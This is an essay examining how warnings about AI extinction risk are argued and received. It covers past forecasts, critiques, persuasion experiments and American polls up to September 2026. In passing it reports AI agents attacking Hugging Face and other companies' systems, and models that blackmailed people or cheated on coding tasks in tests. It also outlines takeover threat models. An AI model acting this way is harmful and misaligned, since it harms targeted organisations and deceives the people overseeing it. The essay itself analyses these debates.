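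Ordinary researchers were more cautious than these quotations suggest. In Donald Michie's survey of the early 1970s, 27 percent of the computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought they would take longer. After about 1973 few experts discussed the prospect, and Muehlhauser thinks the AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs. So there was one period of overconfidence followed by a long period with little discussion, rather than 60 years of continuous false alarms.

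The record is also thin. Of the 65 published forecasts Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of the famous early forecasts were promises by enthusiasts, not warnings. They are a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident about a date, but they are much weaker evidence about whether such a machine would be dangerous.

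### Is it reassuring that nothing has happened yet?

Good's guess of 1978 proved wrong when that year ended without the machine. The claim that machines above a certain level of intelligence would escape human control is conditional, so a year in which nobody builds such a machine does not test it.

An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) illustrates the difference with a doctor whose patient insists on trying an experimental drug. The doctor says that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 and then 500, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had said only that one of the doses might kill, not that any particular dose would.

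How much a calm period should lower a listener's confidence in a warning depends on how likely a disaster was under the warner's model. Suppose a listener thinks the model has a 20 percent chance of being right. If it is right, there was a 50 percent chance of a disaster by now, and if it is wrong, there was never going to be one. Out of 100 such cases, the model is right in 20, and a disaster has already happened in ten of those. The model is right in ten of the 90 calm cases that remain, so its chance of being right falls from 20 percent to about 11. A second calm period of the same kind would lower it to about 6.

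If the model had given only a 10 percent chance of disaster by now, the absence of disaster would lower the listener's confidence in it from 20 percent to about 18 percent. If it predicted danger only above a level that no machine has yet reached, all 100 cases would be calm whether or not it was right, so the listener should stay at 20 percent.

The doctor's patient was partly right: each safe dose did make it more likely that the drug was harmless. Suppose there were five equally likely possibilities at the start: the drug becomes deadly at 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 milligrams, or it is harmless at all of these doses. After three safe doses, only the last two possibilities remain. The chance that the drug is harmless and the chance that the next dose kills have both risen from 20 percent to 50.

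Even an alarm that will probably prove false can be worth raising. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the site LessWrong, points out that if losing the flock is 100 times as bad as turning out for nothing, it is worth up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. A commenter replied that the neighbours have less at stake than the shepherd. If a saved flock is worth only ten wasted trips to them, they will stop coming long before the shepherd should stop shouting, and nobody will be there when the wolf arrives. The essay recommends keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them, instead of denouncing anyone whose warning does not come true. That would help only with people who state their probabilities. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus worries that people who keep announcing that AGI is imminent are using up the public's patience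 before it arrives.

Critics fairly reply that if past evidence cannot count against a claim, it cannot support the claim either, so the support must come from somewhere else. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about today's systems, rather than demanding to see a hostile superintelligence first. Without such predictions, they argue, one could explain away anything. For example, when a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office, it is logically possible that the cookies are part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

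This demand is reasonable, but it should also apply to people who are confident that AI will stay under control. Both they and people who predict danger only from more capable machines expect weaker machines to cause no catastrophe, so the absence of one so far does not favour either view. As other evidence, Barnett and colleagues say that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them. That is real evidence about machines too weak to resist correction, but the two sides disagree about whether it applies to stronger ones.

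### Did the arguments change after 2014?

The complaint that the case keeps changing has a factual basis. According to *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019), a paper written at Bostrom's own institute, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that misaligned goals were the source of the danger, that a sudden jump in ability would bring it about, and that an existential catastrophe was likely.

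Much of the argument relied on the jump. Without it, other machines would be nearly as strong as the leading one, so no single machine could easily take over. People could learn from their mistakes, and weaker machines would presumably try to hide their aims, do it badly and get caught. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later argued for concern without assuming a jump. They thought human values could gradually lose their influence over the future if misaligned systems spread through the economy. Others emphasised dangers that do not require misalignment, such as malicious use, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people care about. Adamczewski observed that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that harms unrelated to misalignment would rarely be existential in scale.

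Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, examined the older arguments in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He argued that Bostrom's claims that intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that most goals give a machine reason to seek power, fall well short of showing that the risk is high, though people had often presented them as nearly enough. He did not reject the claims themselves. He compared this to finding a gap in a mathematical proof, where one can reasonably suspect that the theorem is true and that somebody will fill the gap. The remaining intuition is that people could not stop machines that were more powerful than they were and had different goals, and that the differences might be hard to spot in advance. Garfinkel was not sure that anyone could turn this into a rigorous argument.

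Some readers of Adamczewski's paper doubted that much had changed. One suggested that people who feared malicious use had already held that view in 2010 and had since joined the group whose views Adamczewski was describing. If so, the group's membership changed more than its members' opinions did. Another pointed out that the supposedly newer worry about arms races makes most sense if people expect a sudden jump, since otherwise being first matters less. A third thought that many people had always considered a jump unlikely but worth preparing for, so they had less to retract. Other defenders describe the early arguments as a rough outline that later work filled in.

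Whether a shift in the argument is a bad sign depends on how people's confidence responds. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent because they expected a sudden jump, and then stopped believing in the jump, should either lower the figure or explain what new reason supports it. If the figure never moves when the reasons change, it probably wasn't based on them. But refusing to revise the argument would be worse. Barnett and colleagues criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for failing to anticipate language models, so they can hardly object when other people revise the argument to account for those models.

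The emphasis has also partly returned to an earlier argument. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, one of his main reasons was that AI was helping to build its successors, which is close to what Good argued in 1959.

### Films, sales pitches and people who keep building

A listener may also have a film in mind. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that talk of extinction is a fantasy, and appears under a still of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*. President Trump answered the September warnings partly by saying that robots would not be attacking people any time soon. Hardly any of the people who gave those warnings had mentioned robots. Film audiences need a villain they can see, but a dangerous machine might never have a body. Someone who rejects the film's plot can easily believe they have rejected the argument. The people giving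 the warnings are partly responsible, since they have often used fiction themselves. One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about an imaginary AI called Sable.

Suspicion about the motives behind a warning is harder to deal with. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularised the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on the hype about a technology and adds to it. He was mainly criticising academics and journalists who accept a company's boasts and turn them into fears. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied his idea to AI, and by 2026 Jones was using the word for companies that exaggerate the dangers of their own products. Jacobin argues that a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment, and that discussing it distracts from the damage AI already does.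 Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made a similar case in the business magazine *Fortune*.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all such stories "clearly false". He argues that researchers with no company to promote are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The first two points strongly answer the accusation of lying, but they don't fully answer Vinsel, because a sincere warning can still make a product sound impressive, even when a professor with nothing to sell repeats it.

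Still, few companies have promoted a product by saying that it might kill its customers. When Thomas Edison publicised the dangers of alternating current in the 1880s, he was warning about a product sold by his rival, George Westinghouse. People who suspect AI companies' motives have good reason to look for evidence from those who own no shares in them, but they can't infer from their suspicion what that evidence will show.

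People also judge a warning by what the speaker does next. In June 2026, The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* reported that Amodei had called for a freeze on AI development because of worries about self-improvement, and that Anthropic had just released a powerful new model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. "Freeze" was the newspaper's word, and his September essay asked only for a slower pace. Still, the release contrasts sharply with the warning, and Jones makes the same complaint: "Loss of control is a constant fear, say the people in control."

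The usual defence is that rivals would build the technology anyway. That may be correct, but listeners cannot easily tell it from an excuse. Resigning does not solve the problem either. Jacob Coxon resigned, and Jones still dismissed his warning because he gave little detail and no evidence.

### Other ways to make the case

One way to restate a warning that sounds stale is to compare AI with something familiar, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they liken training to evolution. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, while training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like raising a child. A child raised among people who all consider lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

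Their reply is serious, but it shows the trouble with analogies. The debate is now about whether AI resembles evolution or a childhood, and each comparison assumes the conclusion it is meant to support. The critics rely on comparisons too. They argue that AI will pass through a stage when, like Microsoft today, it is hard to control but cannot take over the world. This comparison is useful if future machines face as many outside constraints as Microsoft does.

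A number makes a warning seem more exact. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" was repeated around the world, as a paragraph of reasoning would not have been. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that such figures run from 0 to 99 percent and that nothing can correct them. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, and anyone could check his figure against the next year's deaths. No such records exist for human extinction. If someone puts the risk at 30 percent and all goes well, they can say that this was the 70 percent outcome. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation, argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that imitating mathematics in moral and political arguments only gives an appearance of rigour.

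These are good reasons not to treat 10 percent as a measurement, but weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether, because "it could happen" can mean one chance in a million or nine in ten. By giving a figure, Hubinger at least tells listeners how likely he thinks it is. The Cosmos Institute replies that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on a probability, and that researchers would do better to make narrower predictions that could be proved wrong, such as when models will deceive their testers. Scientists would find such predictions more useful, though journalists are less likely to report them.

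Anyone who wants a warning that can be proved wrong could instead write a scenario with dates. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how a fictional company automates its own research, and in one of its two endings the AI kills almost everyone. The story is specific enough for readers to compare with events. But added detail makes a story less probable as well as more vivid. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before, the chance of the whole sequence is only about 35 percent. The title also names a year, and if 2027 passes quietly, many people will count the scenario as another failed prophecy, as happened with Good's 1978, though the AI Futures Project always thought a later date quite possible.

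Short statements leave out dates and details, but listeners then have to fill in what is missing. The 2023 sentence about extinction gave no reasons, so a sceptic could learn from it who was worried but not why.

*The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* does give a reason, in almost as few words. It argues that human intelligence produced nuclear and biological weapons and AI would supply far more intelligence far faster, so anyone who considers those weapons an existential risk should think the same of AI. The essay acknowledges that AI might help defenders more than attackers, that it might not resemble human intelligence closely enough, and that the weapons might not really be products of intelligence. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* criticizes the usual arguments for making far too many unstated assumptions, and tries to assume as little as possible. Its conclusion is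 therefore modest. A claim of "nontrivial" danger is much easier to defend than a claim of likely extinction, but much less likely to make anyone act.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces the case for AI risk to three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and systems with bad goals will probably end up controlling the future. Stated this briefly, each step sounds plausible until someone asks what its words mean. For example, a machine that kept a house tidy by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each situation would be pursuing a goal in some sense, but it would have no reason to seize the electricity grid.

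The second step depends on how bad a small error would be. Yudkowsky argued that if you leave a single value such as boredom out of a machine's goals, the future could be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that you could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks terrible, yet programs that learn from photographs hardly ever forget the nose. She allows that someone may be able to fill the gaps in the argument, or may already have done so, though she does not know what would fill them. But filling them takes pages, so the argument can't stay short.

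The remaining option is to point to something that has already happened. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody could say the danger was purely theoretical. But most people heard about the attack secondhand. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, describes one widely shared account as a "sci-fi rendition" of the hack and calls the public conversation that September absurd and irresponsible, although he considers anxiety about AI rational. When a retelling is exaggerated, sceptics can correct the exaggeration and ignore the rest.

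People can draw opposite conclusions from the same accurate account. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler, as signs that a friendly manner hides alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all distinctly human, and that such behaviour is rare. The events fit both readings, partly because the models learned from human writing and would probably misbehave in human ways whatever the cause. Small incidents also reassure people when engineers fix the fault, as they usually do, while an incident large enough to convince everyone might be the disaster that the warning was meant to prevent.

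## Does the way the risk is described change people's minds?

Even if the danger is real, talk of human extinction might do harm by drawing attention away from people AI already hurts. In June 2023, a few weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

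There are serious arguments for this view. Legislators, journalists and funders have limited time and money, so what they spend on superintelligence leaves less for problems such as software that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. Present harms have identifiable victims, and governments can act on them now. Companies may also prefer to debate future machines because it costs them less than fixing current products. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The article adds that rich countries tend to decide whose suffering counts as urgent, and that they overlook harm already occurring in poorer ones.

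### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Researchers can test one part of this argument, the claim that people who hear about extinction come to care less about everything else. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only their content would differ.

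The items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These items did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm than the control group did. Participants in the third experiment considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones, whatever they had read.

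One result suggested that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from that result gives a plausible range from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so if such headlines do distract readers, the effect is probably small.

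But these ratings let people call both dangers serious, while a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. A survey experiment also cannot show whether editors drop stories about biased software or where funders send their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question about institutions open. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Testing the claim about institutions would require comparing news coverage, grants and laws before and after extinction became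 a public topic, and allowing for everything else that changed when ChatGPT appeared.

### How far does one article or video move people?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make such risks better known, asked people how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction within a century. In its first study, described in *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each group read one article or watched one video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears or a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

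The study had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from participants being asked the same question before and after an alarming video, since they can guess what the researchers hope to find. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and a commenter pointed out that its American users are unusually liberal and well educated.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items, and concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive. After an item from *The Economist*, 52 percent of participants ranked AI higher among the likely causes of extinction or named it for the first time. For two items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted, the figure was about 30 percent.

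The probability estimates fit that explanation less well. The Fox video raised the average estimate by about eight points, about as much as *The Economist* did. Two articles in *Time* produced the largest increase and one of the smallest. Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand to shut AI development down raised the average by 11 points, and a piece by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about four. Trust in the magazine can hardly explain that gap. Chance might explain it, because in a group of 50, one person who moves from 10 to 90 percent raises the average by 1.6 points.

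### Ten arguments and a decoy

An article combines arguments, anecdotes and a famous name, so it is hard to tell which of them persuaded anyone. In 2024, AI Impacts, which also runs the ESPAI surveys of AI researchers, tried to test the arguments separately, as described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The group used short arguments of the kind collected in its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that capable machines with bad goals would end up controlling the future.

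Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate. In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 points. The effect was much smaller than in the Observatory's studies, perhaps because a paragraph is less persuasive than a whole article or video.

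Some participants instead read a decoy presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Its only point was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11 texts, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. One person rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. These answers suggest that message-testers will learn very little if they only ask whether an argument is compelling.

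Objections had a much larger effect. In an early round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the average estimate rose. Forty people are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the reversal matters because public warnings usually draw objections.

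The argument from expert opinion did worst, though it is the one that campaigners use most in public. The text gave 5 percent as an example of the "substantial credence" that experts put on extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24 percent. A reader of the results suggested that this explains the poor result, since people who trusted the experts would have had reason to lower their estimates. AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy", and with about 45 people per argument, the exact order means little.

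### The Harvard audience

At Harvard University on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares talked for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed arguments and counterarguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

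Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Kestin and Soares use the middle of each band, so they report a rise from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down.

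The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and it was already worried. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, compared with 70 percent of American voters and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls. The results are therefore weak evidence of opinion at Harvard, let alone in the country. Self-selection may also have enlarged the shift, because people who come to hear an argument are probably more willing than most to accept it. People who left early or ignored the second survey may have been less impressed. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, and he had no comparison group.

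People new to the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22 percent raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but these numbers are too small to show that experts saw flaws in the argument that others missed.

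Counterarguments reversed the effect in AI Impacts' poll but not at Harvard, where Soares could answer them. The poll printed objections with no reply, and a reader had proposed adding replies to its texts for this reason. The two audiences were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

### Extinction, jobs or children?

Campaigners who want political action need to do more than raise people's estimate of the risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 people saw sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well,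 especially with Trump voters, and those about existential risk came last.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't measure how much any of them persuades people. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result partly to people avoiding reminders of death and struggling to imagine exponential growth. Their test can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that people find extinction unlikely. They also report that focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of politics as the remedy, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

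Trippenbach and colleagues advocate stronger rules against catastrophic risks, and they recommend campaigning on everyday harms to get them. This reverses the distraction argument, because people worried about extinction are proposing to talk about other harms instead. The strategy might win allies, but people worried about their jobs may demand laws on layoffs that do nothing to control a dangerous machine.

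*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, compared different tones for talking about catastrophe. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read a frightening, hopeful or mixed article. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most.

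All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, but the differences among the three were small enough to be chance. Support also depended on whether readers thought regulation would work, so a warning that convinces people of the danger but not of any remedy may achieve less than its author hopes. Johanna used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences, and she calls the work "highly imperfect".

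Vivid stories have a mixed record. One of the weakest messages in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues was a very short story about an AI therapist that leaves someone unsure what is real. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a climate experiment, found that personalised letters stirred readers' emotions but did not make them do more. That result may not apply to AI, but it is a reason to measure what people do as well as how they feel.

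### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The research firm Engagious happened to compare two ways of making catastrophe believable. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the firm's focus groups, in which participants turned dials to show their reactions to a script as they listened. In July 2026 the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and they no longer found the catastrophic risks implausible.

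The comparison is informative but not rigorous, because Engagious gives no sample sizes and changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction. Participants in the first round had supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince people of that danger to gain support for a law.

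None of these studies isolated the effect of the messenger by giving everyone the same words and varying only the name attached to them. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) instead removed the names from quotations and showed them to almost 6,200 Americans. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's statement about moral discernment in building AI, while 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's praise of AI as perhaps civilisation's best creation. The Pope's words did well without his name, but they are also much harder to disagree with.

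### How long do the effects last?

None of these studies of AI risk followed up with participants to see whether their views had held. Otto suggests, based on earlier research, that about half of such effects tend to persist. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a chatbot, and between 36 and 42 percent of the change in their views remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a September 2026 follow-up to one of its experiments, about four and a half months after the conversations. About 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the Observatory's 6.8-point rise faded as much as the effects in these two papers, one to three points would remain.

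Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that a single message can raise people's estimate of the risk, usually by a few points, at least while they fill in a questionnaire. What the message is about and whether it comes with an unanswered objection seem to matter more than small differences in wording. The evidence on who should deliver the message is weaker. It suggests that a concrete event can persuade people who are unmoved by a list of worried executives, but it does not identify anyone the whole public would believe.

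The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of repetition, because each presented the argument to people only once. In the Harvard audience, people who had already heard a great deal about the subject were no more worried beforehand than newcomers, and their views changed less afterwards. This is weak evidence that hearing the argument again adds little.

Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys that asked Americans to list three possible causes of human extinction. The question did not mention AI. The share who named it rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent after the summer of 2026. The measure is rough because each survey had only about 300 people. It also cannot separate the effect of hearing the warning more often from the effect of seeing AI agents break into other companies'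 systems.

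## How worried are Americans, and how has that changed?

By 2026 far more Americans were worried about AI than excited about it. It is harder to tell whether they had grown more worried, because pollsters often ask a question once and then replace it, and a change in wording can look like a change in opinion. Only repeated questions can show a trend, and Our World in Data points out that comparable figures over long periods are rare.

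The most useful early baseline is a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran through the polling firm YouGov. Forty-one percent supported developing AI and 22 percent opposed it. The survey also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Twelve percent thought its effect would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction, another 22 percent expected it to be bad on balance, and 26 percent expected it to be good. Pessimists about very capable machines thus outnumbered optimists four years before ChatGPT. Later polls asked different questions, so comparing them with these figures can't show how opinion has changed.

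### Concerned, excited or both?

In the best-known repeated question, the Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the whole series of results, ending with a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 50–64 |
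|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Of the 15-point rise, 14 points came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that in 2021 Pew began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew still treats the results as one trend, which seems reasonable because a slightly different introduction is unlikely to have caused the jump between 2022 and 2023.

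Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023, but over those three years it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The fall was steady from survey to survey, so it is probably not a fluke of one sample.

Pew's question compares two feelings and does not measure the strength of either. Someone terrified of extinction and thrilled by new medicines would answer "equally both". Someone who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and very afraid in 2026 would have given the same answer both times. The phrase "daily life" is also more likely to make people think of chatbots and job applications than superintelligence. So the steady results since 2023 do not show that fear of catastrophe stayed the same. YouGov's *AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,099 adults from 31 March to 2 April, let them pick as many words as they liked for their feelings about advances in AI. Of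 those adults, 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical".

Polls that asked about harm show a later rise in concern that does not appear in Pew's results. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 38 percent expected more good than harm. By March 2026 the figures were 55 and 34 percent, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults. The share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, so much of the increase may have come from people making up their minds rather than changing them. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025.

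### How many fear the end of the human race?

Of these polls, only YouGov's have tracked concern about extinction itself over a long period. They ask how concerned people are, if at all, about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter asking for a six-month pause appeared, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). On 20 November, the figure was 43 percent of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). It was down to 37 percent in March 2025 and back to 43 percent that June (YouGov, 2025).

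AI systems improved greatly between April 2023 and June 2025, but fear of extinction did not rise. The dip in March 2025 may be partly noise, since the June survey had only 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about four points.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported in September 2026 that 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Unless moderates and people with no stated ideology were less worried than either group, the share of all Americans who were concerned was above the 43 percent of June 2025.

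In March 2026, YouGov found that 41 percent of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That figure does not belong in this series because some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

Another weakness of the series is that YouGov recruits from a panel that anyone can join. Roser excluded such opt-in polls from his comparison and used only surveys that select people at random. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent agreed. Weighting cannot remove every difference between volunteers and other people, so the level of 43 percent is less certain than the margin of error suggests. The changes over time are more reliable, as long as the panel's bias has stayed about the same.

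### The polls of autumn 2026

In the second week of September, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace made the danger of AI front-page news, and pollsters hurried to ask about it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a *Politico* poll. Its headline goes too far, because people can think AI could destroy humanity without being terrified, just as most people accept that a nuclear war could happen and still sleep at night.

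CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September, 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent thought it would be bad (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). President Trump's main argument against a slowdown is the need to keep a lead over other countries, but when asked to choose, 73 percent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent said it was more important to keep the lead. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, about eight in ten voters had already favoured careful development over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

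From 24 to 28 September the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an Associated Press story published in Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the story, mentioned *The Terminator*, but his first concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

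The highest figure, the 73 percent reported in headlines, came from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September under the same title as the March poll. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent were somewhat concerned.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Respondents had to choose one, so the 52 percent may include many who also fear the agents. Still, a third is a large share for a fear that people in the White House press room had laughed at in 2023.

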